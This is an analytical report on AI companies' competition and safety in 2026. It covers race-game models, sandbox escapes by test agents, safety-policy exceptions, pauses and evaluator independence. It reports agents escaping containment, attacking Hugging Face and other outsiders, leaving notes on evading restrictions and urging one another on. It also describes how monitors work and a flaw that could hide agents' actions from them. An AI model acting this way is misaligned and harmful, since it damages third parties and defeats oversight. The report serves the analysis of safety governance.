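Both companies do better if both take care than if both cut corners, but each does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does. Suppose fines reduce the payoff for cutting corners while the rival takes care from 10 to 6. A company then does better by taking care if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival will too. If both companies also come to fear what happens when both cut corners, so that the payoff for that outcome falls from 3 to 1, a chance of just over 33% is enough.

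The example uses three of the five factors that Askell and colleagues say make cooperation easier: trust in the rival, a smaller gain from exploiting its caution, and a worse outcome if nobody is careful. The other two are a larger gain from mutual caution and a smaller loss from being cautious alone. Some executives have described their own situation in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Executives can say these things without giving anything up, so their statements are weak evidence of what either company would do.

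Companies can also set up their own enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

### Where the models fit poorly

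In the 2013 model, nothing dangerous happens until someone wins, but the harm in 2026 came from tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered a version in which every test carries some risk, so the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Teams then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If enmity is 1 and the teams have no information about capabilities, each chooses half as much safety when both contribute equally to the risk as when only the winner does. This holds as long as neither level of safety reaches the maximum of 1.

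These models also assume that a disaster hurts the competitors themselves, but much of the damage in 2026 fell on outsiders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic kept operating. Fudenberg and Koh's argument that danger encourages restraint assumes that a disaster would end the firms' own profits, so it is much weaker when a company can leave others to bear the harm.

The contest is also repeated, since OpenAI and Anthropic release new models every few months and no release has ended the competition. Askell and colleagues expected repetition to make cooperation easier, because a company that neglects safety can lose its rival's cooperation later. But the rival can retaliate only if it notices, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept up its precautions.

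Repeated competition can also lead companies to take risks. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose safe or unsafe development in each round. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, a safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and each unsafe choice raises the chance that the player loses everything at the end. Players took their opponent's earlier choices into account, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it was a simple game with no colleagues, lawyers or safety policies, so it doesn't show how strong the mechanism is inside a company.

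Several models include penalties for unsafe teams. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an unsafe team can suffer a disaster of its own during the race and lose what it has gained. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover a team's carelessness and reject its product. If an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and they share the market in proportion to speed, the unsafe team gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. A one-in-six chance of exposure is enough to cancel that gain, if one ignores the cost of precautions and the final prize.

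By that measure, even a modest risk of exposure should deter carelessness, but the risk may have been low. Nobody discovered Anthropic's first three break-ins until the company searched its own records.

The models treat safety as a deliberate choice that always slows development. But Anthropic and Irregular left test machines online through a misunderstanding, and checking the connection would have taken little time compared with stopping all cyber tests afterwards. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies may neglect safety without meaning to. Rivalry could still contribute to such mistakes by leaving less time to catch them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next replaces it.

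Companies may move too fast for reasons that have little to do with competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, danger that falls partly on others, and the contest itself. A company without rivals could still be impatient or careless about harm to outsiders. A rushed test is therefore poor evidence of a race unless there is also evidence that the company rushed because of a competitor.

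### Predictions that evidence could check

If rivalry makes dangerous tests less safe in the ways these models describe, several things should be true:

- Companies skip or shorten containment checks more often when a rival is close than when one company is far ahead. Dated test plans and internal messages could show this.
- A company that has fallen behind runs riskier tests than the leader.
- When a rival publishes a strong score, a company with a similar score hurries its next tests. A company far behind does not, unless it thinks it can still catch up.
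- Testers with no commercial rival contain their agents better than companies do, when the agents and tasks are equally difficult to contain.
- Precautions weaken as more serious competitors enter the market.
- Precautions improve after customers or governments punish an accident, and improve most where outsiders are likely to discover the next one.
- Companies are readier to slow down when an outside evaluator can confirm that their rivals have slowed down too.

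## How far did competition cause the test failures?

Outsiders can check few of those predictions because the companies have not published their test plans or internal messages. But they can compare haste under competition with four other explanations for the failures of 2026: a shared contractor's error, training that rewarded persistence and reward hacking, underestimated capability, and ordinary management failure. Each explanation would leave different evidence, though several may be true at once, since a hurried company may also train its models carelessly and handle its alerts badly.

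| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Haste under competition | Staff skip checks or executives overrule warnings to meet a release date, and a rival influences the date | The same lapses at testers with no deadline and no rival |
| Contractor's error | Failures cluster in tests that one firm built | Failures in tests that the firm had no part in |
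| Training | Rule-breaking grows as training goes on, and differently trained models behave differently in the same test | Differently trained models behave alike |
| Underestimated capability | Staff choose containment that would have held earlier models | Staff already knew that the models could get out |
| Ordinary management failure | Alerts reach people who lack the authority or information to act, and similar lapses occur in unrelated work | Informed staff with the power to stop a test deliberately let it continue |

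### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times report. The newspaper saw messages from the exchange, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees, whom the newspaper does not name.

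The safeguard the employees had warned about was missing in July, when OpenAI ran its cyber tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning. That makes the exchange good evidence of haste, but as reported it mentions no competitor, and companies also set release dates to suit customers, investors or their own plans. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of Abundant Security, told the newspaper that OpenAI seemed to have "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". He was judging from outside OpenAI, and his firm works in AI security.

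Release pressure also does not easily explain the failures involving the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI built that model for internal research and never meant to release it. OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. It launched Sol in late June, around the time its staff decided to let the ExploitGym run continue. A deadline for Sol could have affected how OpenAI ran the whole test, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

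Other accounts of early warnings rest on unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", after earlier tests showed that models could escape and attempt real damage. The Stack, a technology news site that quotes the report, does not identify who gave the warning. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran many tests at once, that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data, and that nobody monitored the test system by default. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* summarises these claims and also cites TIME, which reported an unnamed employee as saying that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that OpenAI could not patch every route a creative model might find.

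OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples. A month later, OpenAI's technical report confirmed two of the main points, that monitors of the agents' reasoning had not covered these tests and that agents had left one another notes about getting around restrictions. One person also told Reuters about earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, but Reuters could not establish whether those cases were related to the July attack, according to Security Affairs' *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*.

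One named critic, David Robinson, led OpenAI's work on safety transparency and left after more than three years. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company fixed safety problems only once they appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he said this was nearly impossible to change from inside because everything moved so fast. His account supports the claim that OpenAI was in a hurry, but not the claim that the hurry compromised any particular check.

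Similar complaints predate the contest over cyber scores. In 2024 people close to OpenAI said that it had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, according to Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*. Earlier that year, current and former employees had accused the company in an open letter of racing recklessly for dominance of the industry. If these complaints were right, OpenAI's haste can't be mainly a reaction to Anthropic's cyber results in the spring of 2026.

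### Less time for outside testers

Independent evaluators once had about five weeks to test a model before its launch and now sometimes have as little as five days, according to Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, which reports his figures, attributes the change to companies racing to ship. Other, unnamed testers also told Axios they had days instead of weeks. Nobody has published a list of how much testing time each model received.

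Limited access to the model makes the short testing window worse. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, researchers often share with other testers a single connection that limits how many requests they can send. An evaluator who has five days instead of five weeks can't run a small trial, check the isolation and read the transcripts before starting the full test, and has to skip some of those steps or do them all at once.

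This is fairly good evidence that faster releases reduce outside scrutiny, but much weaker evidence about what caused the break-ins. OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's internal tests, on its own machines, so giving outsiders more time to test them would not have prevented the escapes. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, similarly argued that outside evaluation just before release comes too late, because a model can do harm during training or internal tests.

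### Why harder tests are riskier

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, so it can no longer measure the limits of their abilities. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking" and that scores of 95% across the board could mean companies were training on the test. Cisco had just built a private benchmark for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them.

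Testers then need harder tasks. Published flaws don't work well for this, because a model may have seen the flaw or its fix during training. Canal's company received a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. He said that building it responsibly would mean buying information about these vulnerabilities, known as zero-days, on the exploit market. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price.

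At those prices, the flaws for a test with as many tasks as ExploitGym would cost about $45 million to $90 million. Even 20 tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million, and the test would not stay difficult for long. If testers report a flaw to the software's maker so that users get a fix, the flaw soon becomes public, but keeping it secret leaves those users exposed.

One frontier AI company dismissed Canal's concern and told him that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder". The risk might be modest if the company meant that the model could read public source code, but if it meant that the model could probe live systems, it would be saving money by imposing risk on people who had never agreed to take part. Canal did not name the company, and there is no public evidence that anyone ran such a test. Still, the exchange shows how a tester could connect a powerful agent to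 the internet without intending an attack.

OpenAI tested Astra on recent, publicly known flaws, a compromise that took fewer resources but was still unsafe, since the model found two zero-days while working on them. Stricter isolation also has a drawback. Morris notes in *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, that removing tools or connections may prevent agents from showing the abilities researchers want to measure.

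Saturation would happen even without competition, because models would still improve. Competition may speed it up if companies train for the tests, and it creates demand for tests that can distinguish the leaders. It may also discourage spending on containment. Researchers cited by Morris said that testers largely know how to secure these environments, but that cost and competitive pressure can discourage them from doing so. They gave no example of a company rejecting a specific protection for that reason.

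### Evaluators need the companies' goodwill

Third-party evaluators mostly depend on companies to let them test unreleased models. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. He attributed short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to that dependence.

An evaluator offered five days to test a model can accept and publish limited results, or decline and let the company release the model without them. It can't make the company wait. It may also worry that publishing something embarrassing will lose it access to the next model. These pressures can affect what evaluators ask for even if no company threatens them.

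The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much control a company can have over an inquiry into its own tests. Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes complaints that the investigators had only six days on site and that OpenAI had excluded the agents' earlier escape attempts from the investigation. Those attempts matter most for judging the role of competition, because examining them would show what staff knew and why the tests continued.

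In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact during that investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they feared the company would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI denied punishing them for speaking about safety. It said they had mishandled sensitive information and it had not abandoned its commitment to safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The letter shows what the three feared, but it is not evidence that OpenAI cut access, and all three are parties to the dispute.

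A company with no competitors could keep evaluators just as dependent on it. Competition adds a reason not to delay a release, because another company can sell its own model during each extra week of testing.

### The alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July

OpenAI had two clear chances to keep its agents away from Hugging Face. It could have stopped the ExploitGym run after the alert on 27 June, and it could have held back its cyber tests after the server failed in early July.

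OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for the first decision and says only that the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains the restart by saying that the security team had repaired the package server. Neither account of these decisions mentions a release schedule or a competitor. OpenAI says the people leading the July response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication.

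That is a reasonable explanation for the restart but a poor one for the decision in June. The June responders already knew about the message board, but this information did not reach the people who handled the server failure eight days later. The reforms OpenAI announced afterwards suggest that inadequate procedures were the reason. They include clearer rules on when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. OpenAI was also still building a tool to halt every run of a particular test at once. A company with working procedures would have had most of these measures before the attack.

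OpenAI restarted quickly, with a rebuilt server online less than six hours after it opened a security incident on the evening of 5 July. Around midday on 6 July, the server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI resumed cyber tests the next day, and agents reached the internet about 35 hours after the failed attempts. If staff had recognised the rejected requests as a sign that agents were still looking for a way out, they would have had a strong reason to delay the tests.

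A team might restore a server that fast because of a launch date, or because colleagues needed it for other research, as they did here. Later events don't settle whether launch pressure played a part. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington in the last week of July to push for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model. This shows that he wanted to move fast even after the attack, but he may have had nothing to do with the on-call staff's decisions a month earlier.

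OpenAI has not mentioned schedules, but that is only weak evidence that they played no part. Its technical report focuses on technical lessons, and the company was reviewing its decision-making separately. It was also facing legal scrutiny, so it had little reason to volunteer information about any time pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Messages between the on-call staff and the team running ExploitGym could show whether anyone cited a deadline as a reason not to stop.

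### Did OpenAI underestimate its models?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in a blog post that the attack on Hugging Face had revealed more real-world hacking ability than the company expected, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Soon after the attack, he had told journalists that current models were capable in so many fields that it was easy to lose track of any one of them. Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) adds that he also presented the attack as a sign of how good OpenAI's models were at security work. Because his admission also praises the product, it is weaker evidence that OpenAI underestimated its models than an admission that only embarrassed the company.

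OpenAI had grounds for a higher estimate. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI later concluded that benchmark results had already shown that models without safeguards could find flaws in real software and build working exploits, though nobody could have foreseen the details. OpenAI's staff had also considered escape. On 1 July, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that models might try to take full control of a machine in an "overzealous" attempt to help. The Stack reports that he recommended running each agent in its own small virtual machine and put security ahead of speed.

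Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents had no need to contact the package server, because a person or another agent could have put the packages in a read-only folder for them. That precaution would have been sensible even with much weaker models. OpenAI probably underestimated how well its agents could exploit an ordinary piece of software and how much they could achieve together. But it knew that agents might try to escape, and underestimating them doesn't explain why staff let the run continue after watching agents misuse the server.

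### Ordinary failures of management

If management was the problem, we would expect OpenAI to have also had security lapses unrelated to testing agents. Frenkel and colleagues report that independent researchers found bugs that let them read employees' internal communications, and other weaknesses that could have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. The researchers said OpenAI initially disregarded their reports. WIRED has reported that the Hugging Face attack led the company to re-evaluate its internal safety culture.

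Smaller companies make similar mistakes. Xbow, whose agents test clients' systems for security holes, told Axios that it once forgot to turn on its safety guardrails for a laboratory test. The agent broke into a system, stole login details, and used them to map the target's Slack workspace and probe its cloud accounts. Xbow also has competitors, but this kind of mistake could happen without competition. The blogger mtslive, in *Look at Them, Dancing*, suggested that the leading AI companies may simply be "quite bad at cybersecurity" and could learn from people who secure systems for a living.

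Poor management and haste are hard to tell apart in a company that has grown very fast. Procedures for handling alerts take time to write and practise, and executives who put the next release first may never ask for them. But a young company can also neglect them through inexperience. Training and clear authority would correct inexperience, but a company that ignores its own rules before a launch needs somebody who can enforce them.

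### What training and the contractor explain

Training accounts for much of what the agents did, though not for the failure to stop them. The models had sometimes earned rewards for probing their environment, and they were easily influenced by other agents. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says some agents read the same message board and refused to take part. Training therefore made the attack more likely without making every agent join it.

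OpenAI would want persistent agents even if it had no rivals, because customers pay for agents that finish long tasks. Competition is more likely to affect how carefully it trains them. OpenAI says the scale of its training runs makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. A slower schedule might have left more time to fix faulty tasks, but OpenAI has not said it was short of time.

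The contractor's error explains only the open connections in Anthropic's break-ins and, according to Morris, in Meta's. An unnamed source familiar with Irregular said that the firm continuously reviews its test environments, with outside consultation. But those reviews did not catch an open connection before agents used it. Nobody has published Irregular's schedule or contract for building the tests, so there is no direct evidence that the firm or its clients were rushing.

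### A tester with nothing to sell

The UK AI Security Institute is a public body that sells no model and has no commercial rival, yet its agents also deceived and attacked real people. A dangerous test can therefore go wrong without commercial rivalry. The institute ran the test without dedicated monitoring, a mistake much like OpenAI's.

AISI responded faster than OpenAI. mtslive counts 12 hours between the end of AISI's test and the alert, compared with about a week at OpenAI. That count understates AISI's delay, because the unauthorised activity had begun up to three days before the alert. At OpenAI it had begun 11 days before. However, mtslive points out that AISI's agents were supposed to have internet access, so outside traffic was not suspicious in itself.

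How staff reacted to an alert is more revealing. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alarm within about a day of agents taking administrator rights on the package server, which was no slower than AISI's detection. AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of their alert, while OpenAI's staff let the run continue and the agents kept their access for another week.

One would expect this difference if OpenAI was under pressure to finish and AISI was not, but there are other reasons for it. AISI had 122 runs to stop, so it had less to lose by interrupting them. Its alert concerned data leaving through Tor, which looks more alarming than scanning inside a company's own network. The alert also came a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, which gave anyone testing hacking agents good reason to fear a serious incident. OpenAI's on-call staff in June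 had no such example. AISI is also under some competitive pressure, because faster releases by the companies leave it less time for its own evaluations.

Even without these differences, a single case could not show how far competition causes failures. Suppose rivalry doubled the chance that a test goes seriously wrong, from 5% to 10%. Testers without rivals would still have a serious failure in one test out of 20, and AISI's failure could be one of those. Measuring the effect would require data on many tests of similar difficulty, run by testers with and without rivals, including those in which nothing went wrong.

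### How much of the blame belongs to competition

The evidence best supports ordinary management failure as the reason OpenAI didn't stop its agents, and training as the reason the agents acted as they did. Much of that evidence comes from OpenAI's own admissions. The contractor's error is equally well supported as an explanation for the break-ins it covers. OpenAI executives reportedly answered a warning about monitoring by saying that the tests had to meet a release date, so haste probably contributed there. There is no comparable evidence of haste at Anthropic, Irregular or AISI. It is plausible that OpenAI was hurrying because of a rival, but no published document shows this.

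Four kinds of record would do most to change these judgements:

- Safety staffing. The number of people watching tests, compared with the number of agents running, would show whether monitoring kept pace, and whether it thinned out when a competitor released a model.
- Test schedules. Planned and actual dates for containment checks, with the reasons for any change, would distinguish a check that staff forgot from one that they dropped to save time.
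- Near misses. The public knows mainly about agents that reached outsiders. Failed escapes, false alarms and runs that staff stopped early would show how often containment works, and whether it works less well before a launch.
- Refused protections. If a company turned down stronger isolation or a longer outside test, the written reason might mention cost, difficulty or a competitor's release.

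## Do companies keep their safety commitments when rivals move ahead?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Early versions of all three set conditions for halting development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But a company that halts gives its competitors time to catch up or pull ahead, so each policy also has to cover what the company will do if a rival doesn't halt.

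### What the policies allow if a rival goes ahead

Anthropic has changed its position the most. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this condition is that if a careful company pauses alone, a careless one may take the lead. But the condition also means that Anthropic promises the least restraint when the race is closest, which is when the race models predict the most danger.

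OpenAI's 2025 framework has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". OpenAI set itself four conditions for doing so:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
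- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The exception drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI itself judges whether each condition is met, except for the public acknowledgement, which anyone can check. The third condition is also fairly loose, because once one dangerous model is available, a company can argue that a second adds little risk.

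Under the fourth condition, if OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attacks and a rival releases a model whose safeguards stop 60%, OpenAI could relax its own to 70% but not to 60%. If the rival had the same rule, it couldn't use OpenAI's 70% to justify going below 60%. Two companies that both followed the rule therefore couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, although either could still lower them for some other reason.

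OpenAI still had this exception in summer 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it promised to revise the framework but did not mention the exception. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it linked to the page that contains the exception. Neither of its main posts on slowing Astra's development relied on the exception.

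Google DeepMind was vaguer, warning in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong the same year, quotes a provision under which internal bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Outsiders can't tell from either provision how far Google would lower its standards to keep up with a rival.

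### The pauses of 2026

These policies were tested in the months after the July break-ins, when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work while competitors kept releasing models. Much of the work they stopped was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks.

| Date in 2026 | Work stopped or resumed | New models |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI stops research runs that can execute code or reach the internet; Anthropic stops its cyber tests | |
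| 7 August | OpenAI pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules | |
| 12 August | | xAI releases Grok 4.6 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks; its largest run is still on hold | |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest run | |
| 1 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | | OpenAI starts releasing GPT-6 Astra |
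| 20 September | OpenAI's second pause begins after another agent gets online | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 30 September | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training its most advanced models | |

The dates of the xAI and Anthropic releases come from 9to5Mac and Reuters, and the date of Google's announcement from 9to5Google.

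OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. It allowed smaller training runs while the largest stayed on hold. OpenAI did not say when the hold on the largest runs began, but if it began on 20 July, when the company traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it lasted less than six weeks. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs.

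OpenAI's slowdown on Astra is the clearest case of a company keeping a written commitment. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and a White House official said the company had volunteered information about the delay. But keeping the commitment did little to weaken OpenAI's competitive position. It began releasing Astra less than four weeks later, two days after Anthropic's new model came out.

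Anthropic did more than its rewritten policy might suggest. Besides stopping its cyber tests, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so it had not stopped preparing new products.

OpenAI's September pause is a better test, because two rivals launched models during it. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and halted evaluations and other work in which those models used tools. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October.

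The pause lasted 11 days, during which Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI didn't end the pause when Opus 5.5 came out. It restarted the day after Google's announcement but attributed this to completed repairs, and no public evidence shows that the announcement influenced the decision. Still, 11 days is a short time in model development, so the pause shows little about what OpenAI would do if safety required a six-month pause.

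Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more. The company had planned a public release for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI still cited the model as an example of one it was holding back. Customers could buy newer models from Anthropic in the meantime, though OpenAI had GPT-6 Cyber to sell that month.

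### What the response cost

Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The estimate leaves out engineers' time and the delays to research, which OpenAI called substantial but did not quantify.

Monitoring uses computing power for as long as it runs. OpenAI estimated that its new monitors use roughly 20% as much as the model activity they watch. At that rate, a company with a fixed amount of computing power that monitors everything its models do can run about a sixth less activity than it could without monitoring. Because a competitor can gain capacity by skipping monitoring, it is the kind of precaution that the race models predict companies will drop when a rival gets close. There is no public evidence so far that OpenAI has dropped it.

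### How OpenAI's testing changed

OpenAI now trains its frontier models in sandboxes with few privileges to keep them off the live internet. The sandboxes run inside virtual machines that separate the models from the underlying computer, and further barriers isolate the whole group of machines. OpenAI also reduced systems' permanent access and removed vulnerable shared services. The July agents had escaped through the shared package server.

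OpenAI has also closed the gap that left its July cyber tests unmonitored. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the requirement covers any use of the model with tools.

The monitoring starts with small detectors that examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token. If they detect something suspicious, larger AI systems examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the rest of the run. Serious cases go to safety, security and research staff.

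When OpenAI tested the new system on recordings of the July attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors. The September escape is better evidence, because it was a new incident. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that agents were getting out.

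Staff can also act on an alert faster. OpenAI built what it calls a control room, which can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command. The control is in the systems that run the models, so each experiment doesn't need its own way to shut down. Somebody still has to give the command, and in June the on-call staff decided that their run did not need to stop.

During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack the new barriers. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired what they found before resuming training. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not yet released a new version. Even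 a company that isolates its agents carefully can depend on outside developers for repairs.

OpenAI reported that in this exercise it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That doesn't rule out a difficult route, and the July agents kept working for days. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which ran the outside investigation of the July attack, reported flaws they had found in a separate review earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

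OpenAI also changed its training to reward models that recognise a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. It is also training agents to distrust instructions that other agents have no authority to give. In a simulation based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed that simulation after the July attack, and it later held back Astra's successor, reportedly over the same kind of misconduct. One model's good results on one test are therefore weak evidence of how the next model will behave.

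The most ambitious change is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has proposed making such a case before training starts. In November it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release. A case made before training could catch dangers that a review before release would miss. The July attack, for example, came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. However, OpenAI's own reviewers would still decide whether the argument was good enough.

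Anthropic gave similar advice in a paper published in November, recommending that developers run cyber tests in restricted environments with real-time monitoring, according to Business Standard.

### Amodei's proposal and OpenAI's response

Most of the evidence for these improvements comes from the companies that made them. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that "we can't trust them completely" to tell the public whether their models are safe. He also said that the tests companies publish before a release may not reflect how they have used the model internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

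Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered a partial remedy in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and proposed three steps: embedded evaluators in each company, coordination across the industry on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it can take on its own.

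OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Elon Musk also backed Amodei's call. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the evaluators but warned against letting a few organisations control oversight.

This is evidence that rivalry can raise standards as well as lower them. Once Anthropic had promised to let in evaluators, OpenAI would have looked less careful if it had refused to do the same. But doing so does not itself require a company to slow down, so it was the easiest part of Amodei's proposal to copy.

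Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, did not support the call to slow down. He argued that a company shouldn't release a product if it lacks confidence in the product's safety, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Huang's rule applies to releases, but the harm in the cyber tests happened before or apart from any decision to release a model.

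### Can Accenture judge its business partner?

On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators could watch models develop during training, speak directly to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. This would address a weakness of earlier outside reviews, in which evaluators saw a finished model for a few days or read material the company had chosen. But Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

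The main objection is that Accenture does other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other companies adopt Claude. Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on the model. An evaluation that damaged customers' trust in Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, even if its fee for the evaluation stayed the same.

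On the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They set three minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The joint business group appears to break the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also connects the letter to the business group.

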